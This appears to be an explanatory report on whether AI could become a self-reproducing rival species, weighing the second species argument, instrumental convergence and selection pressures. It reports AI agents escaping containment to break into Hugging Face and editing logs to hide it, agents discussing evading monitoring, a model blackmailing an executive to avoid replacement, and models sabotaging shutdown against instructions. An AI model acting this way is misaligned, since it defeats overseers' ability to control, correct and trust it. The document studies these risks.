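# Could a New Artificial Species Threaten Humanity? The Idea and Its Plausibility as a Peacetime Security Risk

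## What is meant by a new artificial species

A new artificial species would be a population of engineered things, whether software, machines or living cells, that makes more of its own kind and passes its traits on to its descendants. Some biologists, philosophers and AI researchers argue that people are on the way to making one. They fear that it would compete with humans for energy, land, materials and influence, much as one animal species competes with another, and that humans could lose control of their future or die out. This could happen without a war or an attack. Critics answer that AI systems are products that companies build, copy and can switch off.

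### Why AI systems are not a species in the usual sense

Biology students usually first learn Ernst Mayr's 1942 definition of a species as a group of populations whose members breed with one another and not with outsiders. AI systems do not meet this definition because they do not mate. A company makes a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, by training it, which means running a learning procedure that sets billions of numbers called weights. To get a second one, the company makes an exact copy of the file that holds the weights.

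A population that does not mate can still be a species. Bacteria reproduce by dividing, and microbiologists sort them into species by descent and genetic similarity. Unlike a language model, however, a bacterium reproduces itself. The working definition of "artificial species" is therefore a population that makes more of its own kind and passes on traits, the two features that matter for a threat. This definition is a convenience for argument, not a biological classification, and it does not require interbreeding, consciousness or intelligence.

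William Haseltine, a former professor at Harvard Medical School, argues in *A New Form Of Life* (2026) that AI is already alive. He defines life by reproduction, variation, selection and the use of energy from the environment. He answers the objection that a living thing cannot depend on human-built hardware by comparing AI to a virus. A chemically synthesised viral genome does nothing on its own, but inside a cell it directs the cell's machinery to make copies. Errors build up in these copies, and some variants last. In his view, needing data centres does not rule out AI being alive, since viruses need cells and people need an atmosphere.

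The comparison with viruses answers the objection about dependence, but it does not show that AI systems reproduce. A viral genome directs its own copying, whereas a file of weights on a disk cannot do this, and engineers decide how many copies run. One can accept Haseltine's use of the word "life" and still think this difference determines whether there is a danger.

### Why copying is not yet evolution

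Self-replication means making a working copy of oneself without human help. Computer worms, programs that spread between computers over a network, have done this since the 1980s. Evolution by natural selection requires more. In 1970, the evolutionary geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that are together enough for it to occur. The members of a population must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents in those differences (heredity), and the differences must affect how many offspring each member leaves (differences in reproductive success).

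If a program copies itself onto an empty machine once an hour, and every copy does the same, there will be two programs after one hour and 1,024 after ten. The population will have grown about a thousandfold without evolving, because its members are all identical.

Suppose that one copy lands on a faster machine and copies itself every half hour. Its offspring land on ordinary machines and copy themselves every hour again, so the difference in speed is not inherited. Suppose instead that an error alters the program's own file so that its offspring also copy themselves every half hour. If one program of each type starts at the same time, after ten hours there are 2^10 = 1,024 of the slow type and 2^20 = 1,048,576 of the fast one, which makes up 99.9 per cent of the total. After t hours the ratio of fast to slow is 2^(2t) / 2^t = 2^t, so it doubles every hour. An error that only changed the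 programmer's name in a comment line would also be inherited, but the share of programs carrying it would stay roughly the same.

No program in the example wants anything, but the slow type still dwindles if the empty machines run out and copies begin to overwrite one another.

Lewontin's conditions can hold regardless of who or what does the copying. The process is controlled breeding when people decide which systems to copy, as farmers do with wheat, and uncontrolled reproduction when systems copy themselves and no person decides which of them persist. AI developers already keep the models that do well, alter them and drop the rest, which is at least a loose kind of breeding. Some biologists now write about "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution.

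### Tools, agents and lineages

People discussing this subject often misunderstand each other because one has a tool in mind and another a population. The technology investor Elad Gil makes this complaint in a blog post that separates the two kinds of danger. A tool does harm when somebody misuses it or it malfunctions, and Gil's examples include an AI shutting down a power grid or helping to design a virus. He thinks this picture is probably right for the short run, and that humanity would survive even the worst of it because people could, as a last resort, shut down every data centre and computer and start again. He sees a different problem once AI systems write their own successors, evolve and control robots. An owner decides what a tool may use, but two species that want the same lithium mine would have to negotiate or fight over it.

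An agent falls between a tool and a species. It is a system that pursues an objective, which may well come from a person, through a series of actions it selects itself. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, calls today's AIs "internally hollow" in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) and says that they exist to accomplish goals that humans set. Whether or not they are hollow, the AI agents he describes in the same essay acted against the wishes of the people who ran them. In 2026, OpenAI's evaluators told some 1,200 agents to maximise their score on a test. Each was supposed to stay sealed in its own container, but the agents built a message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and combined stolen credentials with a software flaw that nobody had yet patched to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also edited their logs to hide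 what they had done.

The episode did not involve a lineage, meaning a line of descent in which later members inherit traits from earlier ones. OpenAI's agents did not need to produce descendants to do what they did. An agent can exist without leaving any descendants, and a lineage can consist of things that are hardly agents at all, such as influenza viruses. The artificial species described in the warnings would be a lineage of capable agents, so neither epidemics nor single misbehaving programs are a very good guide to it.

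### The candidates

Software agents are the most discussed candidate. Copying a file takes little time and few resources, so programs that installed themselves on new machines and passed changes on to their copies would face few of the delays that slow down living things. Self-reproducing machines would have to build their copies from metal and silicon. Gil imagines robots good enough to build the factories that make more robots, and he regards giving AI a physical form as the step that people would find hardest to undo.

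Engineered organisms have an advantage because living cells already reproduce. Thought Economics' *michael levin* describes how the biologist Michael Levin and his laboratory at Tufts University got frog cells to form new organisms called xenobots. The open questions are how far people can redesign a living thing and whether the result could survive outside the laboratory.

Human-AI composites are the oddest candidate. Gil reports that some AI researchers hope to keep pace with AI by merging with it through brain-machine interfaces. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) expect a looser composite that needs no surgery, in which advanced AI arrives as societies of agents that share a network with people and together outdo any single model. They liken this to the great transitions in the history of life, such as the one from single cells to multicellular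 bodies. Cells became parts of a new kind of organism when the body as a whole began to reproduce. A company that runs on people and AI agents is already a composite, but by that standard it would belong to an artificial species only if such companies made more companies and passed on their traits.

### Where the idea comes from

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) traces the worry back to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines might one day hold "supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". Writing to a New Zealand newspaper four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Butler applied Darwin's theory to machines. In his version, people bred the machines by improving each generation, and would eventually be to them what horses and dogs are to people. Alan Turing took up the theme in 1951, telling the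 public to expect intelligent machines eventually to "take control".

Neither man explained how a machine could reproduce. The mathematician John von Neumann did so in the late 1940s, with a theoretical design. His automaton had a written description of itself, a part that built whatever the description specified, and a part that copied the description into the new machine. A chance error in the description would alter the offspring and pass to later generations. Von Neumann had shown that machines could in principle have heredity and variation, and so could evolve if some variants reproduced more than others.

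In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, introduced another kind of descent, through design rather than natural selection. As Vold and Harris explain his reasoning, a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec expected intelligent machines to inherit human culture instead of human genes, and he was content to see them as humanity's offspring and heirs.

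Vold and Harris say academics wrote little about the danger until the 2010s, when interest revived partly because of the success of deep learning, the method behind today's AI. They also complain that films have taught people to picture conscious machines deciding to destroy humanity, whereas scholars worry about capable systems that are indifferent to human values.

### Who speaks of a species in 2026

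In September 2026 Josh Engels, a researcher who had recently left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, told the BBC that in a sense it is better to regard AI as a second species, which people are practically bringing to life, than as a technology. He added that such a species could have many ways to gradually take away people's influence over their own future. The Russian state broadcaster's website reported the interview in *ИИ может стать новым видом, который человек не сможет контролировать* (Лаврентьева, 2026). Engels now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) quotes his view that there is a "terrifying chance" of immense harm from AI within five years, though he gives no figure for it. He worries mainly about AI systems that help to build more capable successors, which nobody yet knows how to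 keep in line with human intentions.

Engels's remark echoes the second species argument that, because humans dominate other animals through intelligence, a more intelligent artificial species could dominate humans. He qualified the comparison with "in a sense" and did not claim that AI systems already breed.

Suleyman had earlier used the image more hopefully in a TED talk, *AI is turning into something totally new*, which offered "a new digital species" as a metaphor for what the industry was making. By September 2026 he was using it as a warning. He told the BBC that if companies build AIs that set their own goals and acquire money or assets, they are seeding a "silicon species" that will compete with people for resources "no matter how much it cares about humanity and loves us", according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Everybody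 Must Be Aligned'* (2026) reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, welcomed his remarks as the kind of conversation the world needs to have.

Suleyman holds that AIs have no motives but might still become a rival species. He resolves this apparent contradiction by pointing to how companies train them. He criticises Anthropic, a Microsoft competitor that trains its model Claude on a document it calls a constitution. In it, Anthropic writes that it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient (a being whose interests count morally), and that the possibility is serious enough to call for caution. Suleyman argues that a model trained on such passages will act as though it had rights to defend, whether or not it feels anything. Experiments could test this prediction about behaviour. The dispute over whether AIs are conscious may matter little to whether they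 could become a rival species, since viruses compete and spread without consciousness.

The philosopher John Gray (2026), in *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, prefers the image of aliens "of our own making". He points to Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, where agents discussed how to evade human monitoring and founded a religion. Some observers suspected that humans had tampered with the forum. Even if none had, agents can talk to one another as a group without producing descendants.

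### What kind of risk, and what it would take

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risks are the wider class of risks of very large harm. Vold and Harris explain the difference using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of disasters by scope (how many people they affect) and severity (how badly). An existential disaster is extreme in both, since it affects nearly all future generations and either kills people or permanently ruins their lives. Nuclear war illustrates the difference, since it could kill on an unprecedented scale, yet experts give it a fairly low probability of ending the species. If it did, the cause would more likely be indirect, through uninhabitable land and lost resources. Vold and Harris think that AI, too, is less likely to cause extinction directly than indirectly. A rival that took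 over energy and land would be an indirect cause, as habitat loss is for other animals.

This report uses "peacetime security risk" to mean a danger serious enough to concern the state that can arise without war or armed attack, through accident, escape, commercial competition or neglect. Vold and Harris use three categories of AI risk: accidents, misuse and structural risks. Structural risks arise from the way a technology changes its political or military surroundings. Accidents fit the peacetime definition easily, and so do structural risks when the pressure is commercial. Misuse can also happen in peacetime, but it requires someone who intends harm. The definition focuses on dangers that can build up while everyone involved is pursuing an ordinary goal, such as beating a competitor to market.

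For an artificial species to become such a danger, four things have to come about:

1. Reproduction. The systems make more of their own kind, with traits that carry over, faster than they disappear.
2. Conflicting behaviour. What the population does to persist or to reach its goals works against human interests.
3. Means of subsistence. The population obtains computing power, energy, materials or money even when people would rather withhold them.
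4. Failure to stop it. People notice too late, cannot act, or choose not to, and the result is loss of control, a state in which the systems act outside anyone's control and nobody can readily regain it.

Familiar cases fail at different steps in the chain. Cattle reproduce in enormous numbers but stay where farmers keep them. A computer worm reproduces and does damage, but it depends on other people's machines and loses access to most of them once engineers write a patch. The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved badly but did not establish a line of descendants. Suleyman's warning about AIs with their own goals and assets concerns conflicting behaviour and subsistence, and he largely assumes that the systems could multiply.

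Reproduction also distinguishes the species claim from the better-known argument about uncontrollable AI. In Vold and Harris's reconstruction of that argument, people could build an AI with a decisive advantage over human intelligence and might be unable to control it. Its goals need not match human values, because intelligence and goals are logically independent. It would tend to seek survival and resources because they help with almost any goal, a thesis philosophers call instrumental convergence. The argument's conclusion is that people could build AI that poses an existential threat, and a single machine would be enough. If the machine can reproduce, shutting down one copy no longer removes the threat, and selection becomes a second source of harmful behaviour, even in systems given harmless goals. But the reconstructed argument addresses only whether such a system is possible, and a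 government deciding what to spend on prevention also needs some idea of how likely it is.

The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of four steps, each conditional on the steps before it: reproduction, conflicting behaviour, subsistence, and failure to stop the lineage. As an illustration, putting each step at 50 per cent gives about 6 per cent for the chain, while putting each at 90 per cent gives about 66 per cent, so moderate disagreements about the steps become large disagreements about the threat. The steps also depend on one another. A lineage that pays for its own computing time is harder to shut down than one that runs on its maker's account, so anyone who raises the estimate for subsistence should probably also raise the estimate for failure to stop it.

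## The argument from human dominance over other animals

About ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas now depend on people to leave them forest, and they can do nothing about it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world that contains machines much more intelligent than they are.

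The argument behind the gorilla problem is usually called the "second species" argument, a name from Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote that human intelligence lets people run complex societies and use advanced technology, and so control the world more than any other species does. He argued that AI systems will eventually do better than people at the tasks by which people keep that control. If the systems do not want to obey, he wrote, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

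In a 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduced this argument to one premise and a conclusion. The premise is that AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people) would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans. The conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith calls this "very far from airtight logic", but he often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk.

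### The argument in steps

Katja Grace and two co-authors wrote out a fuller version for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, in *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024). Slightly rearranged, it runs:

1. When humans and other animals need the same land, what humans want tends to prevail.
2. It prevails because humans have superior cognitive abilities.
3. AI will overtake humans in cognitive abilities.
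4. If another "species" with superior cognitive abilities appears, humans will lose control over the future.
5. So humans will lose control, and the future will lose most of its value.

Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, attribute human dominance to coordination as well as cognition, and conclude only that AI will dominate humans. This narrower conclusion is easier to defend because the comparison with gorillas is about who controls whom. Whether the future would lose its value depends on what AI systems did with their control, and we can't infer that from the history of gorillas.

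Both versions lack a step about motives. A person who can outwit any gorilla may still leave its forest alone. Ngo adds this step by breaking the argument into four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, the goals will conflict with human ones, and the AIs will therefore gain control of humanity's future. He ranks the claims by his confidence in each, assuming the earlier ones are true. He is surest that people will build such AIs and least sure that the AIs will pursue large-scale goals of their own. He worries that he may have relied too much on anthropomorphism, the habit of treating other things as if they were human. He adds that humans succeeded not only because of their intelligence but also because of their "relentless drive to survive and thrive".

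### Did intelligence make humans dominant?

In Campanella's (2024) retelling of the gorilla problem, humans developed much bigger brains, which led to "effective world domination". Brain size alone cannot explain human dominance, because an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's, and Neanderthals died out despite having brains about as large as ours.

Grace and her co-authors suggest that people dominate other animals through culture rather than individual cognitive ability. People talk to one another and store what they learn in books, tools and institutions. History gives this some support. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, but the chainsaws and bulldozers that clear gorilla habitat are recent, and people developed them without evolving bigger brains. Preindustrial culture could also be deadly. The philosopher Maarten Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying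 Yet?* that humans drove several species of very large animals to extinction in the late Pleistocene, before anyone farmed.

If culture explains human dominance, the second premise needs rewording, but AI systems do not obviously lack culture. Developers train them on a large part of the written record, and copying a file can transfer whatever one system learns to another. Ngo expects copying and cultural learning among many AGIs to matter a good deal in the progress from human-level systems to much more capable ones. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had already used their own message board to pool what they found.

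The cultural explanation also raises the standard for AI, which would have to outdo a civilisation with governments, engineers and other AI systems at its disposal, not just outthink a clever person. Boudry points out that AIs that escaped human control would have to compete with AIs that remained under it.

Grace and her co-authors also ask whether intelligence brings dominance elsewhere in nature. Elephants are far more intelligent than moths, yet it is hard to say in what sense elephants have dominated moths. One reasonable reply is that elephants and moths want different things. Another is that intelligence may matter only once a species has enough of it to build up technology. But only humans have crossed that threshold, so both replies leave the fourth premise as a generalisation from one species.

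The argument also depends on which abilities count. Grace and her co-authors observe that a calculator is better than every human at sums but does not dominate anyone. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), lists the calculator among arguments that "hardly merit refutation". He gives a fuller answer to a related argument by Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, that intelligence has many dimensions and "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, he says, people are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive "only because we deign to allow it".

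Russell's reply works against Kelly's argument and also explains what is wrong with the calculator example. An AI could threaten human dominance without beating people at everything, but beating them at just any task would not be enough. Ngo's wording is the most useful here because he refers to the tasks by which people maintain control, which presumably include planning, persuasion, invention, organising others and noticing threats.

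Even a large advantage in all of these need not lead to extinction. Grace and Young note that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because colonies lost control of their own affairs for generations and the peoples of the Americas suffered catastrophic losses after Europeans arrived. The colonisers were also human, so they could intermarry with the people they ruled, depend on their labour and come to feel ashamed. Still, the example shows that a group can lose control of its future without going extinct, as gorillas have done. Discussions of the gorilla problem often conflate these two outcomes.

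### What causes extinctions

AI researchers Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar think the argument gets its biology wrong. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, they reject the idea that more intelligent species "naturally" exterminate less intelligent ones. Humans have done so, but the researchers know of no other species that has. Less intelligent organisms have also wiped out more intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, some 370 million years ago, land plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Scientists believe this helped to cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

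Richards and colleagues also deny that species form a ranking with a top place for AI to take. Species depend on one another in a web, and when biologists speak of dominance they usually mean a relation between members of the same species. One species causes another's extinction by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by altering the climate or habitat on which the other depends. They argue that AI is doing none of these, because people supply its energy and chips, it cannot physically hunt anyone, and people decide how much it affects the climate.

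Richards and colleagues are right about the ranking. Defenders of the argument should give that ranking up, since their argument doesn't need it. People wanted farmland, timber, minerals and roads in the places where gorillas lived, and rarely set out to exterminate them. Richards and colleagues themselves list this kind of habitat change among the causes of extinction, and it requires neither hostility nor a contest for first place. Their Devonian example strengthens this reply. Plants had no intelligence or hostile intent, but they changed the conditions of life for everything else. An artificial lineage that spread widely might be dangerous in the same way, even if it were less intelligent than people.

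Richards and colleagues discuss habitat change almost entirely in terms of carbon emissions, comparing AI's emissions with the much larger ones from construction and transport. But the loss of gorilla forest suggests a broader worry about land, water and electricity. If the number of machines kept growing and people could not limit what they used, humans might run short of all three whatever happened to the climate. Richards and colleagues' answer is that data centres do not build themselves. This answer is strong as long as AI depends on human industry, but that dependence is economic, and the biology of extinction does not guarantee that it will last.

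The same dependence leads Richards and colleagues to expect mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species. An AI that needed people would try to preserve them, as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. Mutualism can be very unequal, though. Cattle have benefited from humans in numbers, with over a billion alive, but farmers decide where they live, when they breed and when they die. In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, Boudry quotes the blogger Noah Smith's hope that AIs will keep people as "well-cared-for pets", which would mean that people escaped extinction but still lost control.

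### Why a machine might compete with people

People clear forests because they are hungry, ambitious or short of money. A machine has no such motives by nature, so the argument needs another reason for it to compete. The reason usually given is instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek survival and resources as means to other ends. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed the idea, and Russell summed it up as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead."

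A robot told to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so staying on makes success more likely. Money and energy would help it deal with obstacles. If someone changed its goal to fetching tea, the coffee would not arrive, so the robot has a reason to prevent that too. It only needs to be able to work out what helps or hinders its task, and doesn't need to fear death or love power. The same reasoning applies if the goal is curing a disease or forecasting the weather.

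Russell uses the thesis against two sceptics. Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook, said that AIs would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. The psychologist Steven Pinker accused the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. Russell replies that nobody has to build in such desires, because they will arise as subgoals of whatever objective people build in. He also does not expect greater intelligence to correct a badly chosen objective, just as a self-driving car that becomes a better driver will not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

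The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows that people use the thesis to mean three claims of very different strength:

- **Goal realization:** certain things, such as resources, would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

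The coffee robot example establishes only goal realization. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals will not sacrifice all the others for one. To conclude that AIs would cause a catastrophe, one must also show that they would care so little about people that they would be willing to disempower humanity to gain more power.

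Defenders of the thesis usually reply that AI systems often learn the wrong goals. Thorstad agrees. In one of his examples, a program trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. But he doubts that such mistakes will grow into catastrophic ones. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have a misaligned goal, but not a dangerous one. Language models also understand a good deal about what people want. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

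This small experiment is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question in a chat may differ from its conduct when it has tools, a score to raise and hours to work. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack sought access and concealment as means to a better test score, which is goal pursuit in Thorstad's sense, but the attack fell far short of an attempt to disempower anyone.

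### Can one prove that machines will seek power?

Some researchers have tried to put the thesis on a mathematical footing. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who model an agent that moves from state to state and collects a reward in each. Let R(s) be the reward in state s, and V\*(s) the largest total the agent can collect if it starts there. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent's power in state s is then

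Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

where E is the average over the different rewards that the agent might have. An agent has a lot of power in this sense if it is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they turn out to be. Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options gives at least as much power as one with fewer, under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states.

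In a small example, an agent can either shut down, a state it never leaves, or stay on and settle in any one of three other states. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, an agent that cares about the long run does better by staying on. If there were 99 other states instead of three, shutdown would be the best choice in only 1% of cases.

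Turner and colleagues conjecture from results of this kind that agents which care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they do not prove it. Thorstad objects that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, whereas a catastrophe requires a goal whose pursuit would disempower humanity. For example, an agent may want to keep its options open so that it can save the whales. He also cites work by Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could close off an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

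In one of his objections, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has nine states and the outside world has three, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in three-quarters of all possible orderings of the rewards. By the reasoning that made shutdown look unattractive, most agents should now choose Dreamland, and developers would have an easy way to make them safe. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat Dreamland much like being switched off, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the original result gives little reason for concern either.

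The underlying problem is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Developers push their systems towards goals that people approve of rather than choosing goals at random. They only partly succeed, but we can't work out how often they will fail by counting all possible goals. I think Thorstad is right that neither the theorems nor the familiar stories about coffee show that AI systems will pursue their goals in catastrophic ways.

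Thorstad's bank robber is a single person, but the second species argument is about a population. Hardly anyone who cleared gorilla forest was seeking great power. People wanted fields or timber, which Thorstad would count as ordinary goals. The combined effect was disastrous for gorillas because the people involved gave them little weight and nobody limited how much they took in total. A large population of AI agents, each seeking a modest amount of money and computing power, might likewise leave humans with little room, even if none of them sought to rule. This would require the agents to give human interests little weight, which developers are trying to prevent.

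### Chess engines and agents

Boudry doubts even the more modest claim that capable machines will come to resist control. Evolution gave living things goals that persist from one situation to the next, because animals that did not protect themselves left fewer descendants. Until recently, people knew no other goal-directed agents, so they assume that any intelligent agent will also have lasting goals and protect itself. Boudry sees the gorilla problem as an example of this projection.

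He offers chess engines as the counterexample. Decades of programming have made them far better than any grandmaster, but no harder to control. Within the game, a chess engine pursues only checkmate, yet it will not resist if somebody unplugs it one move before it wins. Boudry uses this example to dispute a warning from three scientists, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, that rising cognitive capacity will close "the very gap that enables human control".

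The example shows that skill alone does not produce a wish to survive. It is weaker evidence about general agents, because a chess engine deals only with a board, its pieces and the legal moves, and so cannot include its power cable in a plan. An agent that reads email, runs commands and searches the internet may well come across a plan to switch it off, and may be able to do something about it. Russell's comparison with a game has the opposite fault. He writes that people can no more "just switch it off" than they can beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares. But AlphaGo is unbeatable only on its board, and its owners could turn it off whenever they liked, so the comparison holds only for a system that can include its own off switch in its plans.

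A reader made a similar point to Boudry in July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, writing that recent AIs are agents that pursue goals over longer and longer periods. Boudry answered that their goals are still limited to the assigned task, and that there was no evidence that the agents had resisted shutdown once Hugging Face's security team stepped in. He conceded one danger. Models learn from text written by people, who resist being killed, so a model may imitate self-preservation closely enough that its behaviour looks the same as the real thing. He would support hard limits on agents that work alone for long periods without proper safeguards.

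Researchers have seen such behaviour in tests. In one simulation, Anthropic's model Claude, acting as an email agent for a fictional company, discovered that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal this. Boudry considers the set-up so contrived that a blackmail threat was the obvious way to continue the story. A reader of the Human Progress newsletter pointed him to a paper in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs, despite an explicit instruction not to. Boudry replied that the same models comply perfectly when the wording or framing changes, which suggests role-play or an effort to finish the task rather than a stable drive to stay alive.

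Boudry is probably right about the drive, but whether a model resists because it wants to live or because it is playing a part makes little difference to the person trying to shut it down. The result also raises a problem for one of his own proposals. He thinks developers should give AIs only conditional goals, to pursue until someone tells them to stop, and he suggests adding a rule against ever resisting shutdown. The models in these tests had such a rule in their instructions and some broke it, so telling a model to accept shutdown is not always enough. Boudry has in mind a stronger measure, in which any resistance would reduce the system's reward to zero, and the tests do not show that this would fail.

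### How much the comparison can support

People can design AI systems, test them and decide when to release them, whereas gorillas' ancestors had no such control over the emergence of humans. Carlsmith mentions this difference when he compares AI with the arrival of aliens, noting that with AI "we get to build the aliens". Russell makes a similar point at the start of *Human Compatible*, where he imagines a superior alien civilisation announcing that it will arrive in thirty to fifty years. He thinks people would panic, yet they have barely responded to the prospect of superintelligent AI, over which they have some influence. That influence is a large advantage over the gorillas, provided that people use it before they depend on systems they cannot correct.

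The second species argument is therefore a reason to worry about loss of control, not a prediction that it will happen. If people build agents that are better than humans at keeping control, and those agents pursue large aims that leave out human interests, people should not expect their present position to protect them. The comparison with gorillas supports that conditional claim fairly well, but it doesn't show how likely either condition is or give grounds for thinking that the result would be extinction.

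Ngo similarly distinguishes how likely the argument is to be correct from how seriously to take it. If people received a message from space that aliens were coming, they might doubt both the message and the aliens' hostility and still think the matter deserved a great deal of work. But he warns against claiming that AI safety should remain a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe were much less than 1 per cent, because a chance that low would probably mean that the concepts behind the argument were confused and needed sorting out first.

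Most of the uncertainty therefore lies in the claim Ngo trusts least, that AIs will have persistent, large-scale goals of their own. Developers might create such goals by accident when they train agents for long and difficult tasks. Natural selection is another possible source. Boudry is less sceptical of this one, and accepts that thousands of generations of blind selection could give machines a real drive to preserve themselves.

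## Selection while people control reproduction

So far, AI development has been a loose kind of controlled breeding. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argued that this process could produce systems that work against people, even if no developer wanted that. Much of the later dispute about AI and evolution responds to his paper.

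### How competition could favour selfish systems

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development despite developers' safety measures. By selfish behaviour he means behaviour that spreads an organism's or system's own information, often at the expense of others. It doesn't require bad intentions. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because a lioness without young cubs is readier to mate. A gene that made male lions care for all cubs would leave fewer copies of itself and die out.

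He thinks AI development will easily meet Lewontin's three conditions. Variation will arise because armies, companies and private users want different things and will adapt general models to suit themselves. Heredity, which he calls retention, requires only that a new version resemble earlier ones. Even developers who train a model from scratch reuse the designs, data and training methods that worked before. Reproductive success will differ because customers adopt some systems and abandon others, and rivals imitate the winners. This can happen without biology, as it did with web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft now promotes Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

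Competition can make these conditions dangerous. In Hendrycks's fictional scenario, a company lets an AI write advertisements and checks its work carefully. After a year without mistakes, the checks seem a waste of money, so the company drops them and just asks the AI for a new campaign. Later it gives the AI a bank account, control over other AIs, and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do the same lose business to competitors that do.

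The companies also give their agents different rules. One tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when nobody will notice, so it will usually earn its owner more. Other companies then copy it. An agent that has become part of a company's daily operations is also more likely to stay in use than one the company can easily switch off.

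Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition erodes caution. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Developers moved to deep learning because it performed better, although they understood the resulting systems less well. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it does not show that they have been selecting for selfishness, because a system that is hard to understand can still follow instructions.

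### Why cooperation might not extend to humans

Evolution also produces altruism. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry members of their group, and sterile worker ants spend their lives serving a queen. Hendrycks goes through the usual explanations for altruism and argues that the mechanisms they describe would make AIs cooperate with one another but not with people.

Reciprocity works when each side has something to offer. Once AIs are far more capable than people, he expects them to gain little from helping us, much as people cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens. Kin selection favours a gene for helping relatives when r × b > c, where r is relatedness, b the benefit to the recipient and c the cost to the helper. Humans and AIs share no ancestry, so r is effectively zero, whereas two copies of the same model are as closely related as identical twins. Competition between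 groups can also favour cooperation within a group, but people would benefit only if groups that included them did better than groups made up only of AIs. Animals that cooperate within their group can also be vicious to outsiders, as chimpanzees are.

Hendrycks argues that AIs' reasoning about morality would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. An AI convinced that it should maximise pleasure might decide that humans use too much space and energy, and replace them with machines that experience more pleasure with the same resources.

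Hendrycks's argument about reciprocity is strongest for a future in which AIs no longer need people. At present a system has descendants only if people keep it, so selection favours systems that are useful to people. Hendrycks accepts that incentives and institutions could make AIs cooperate. The disagreement is over whether people will choose cooperative systems when selfish ones make more money.

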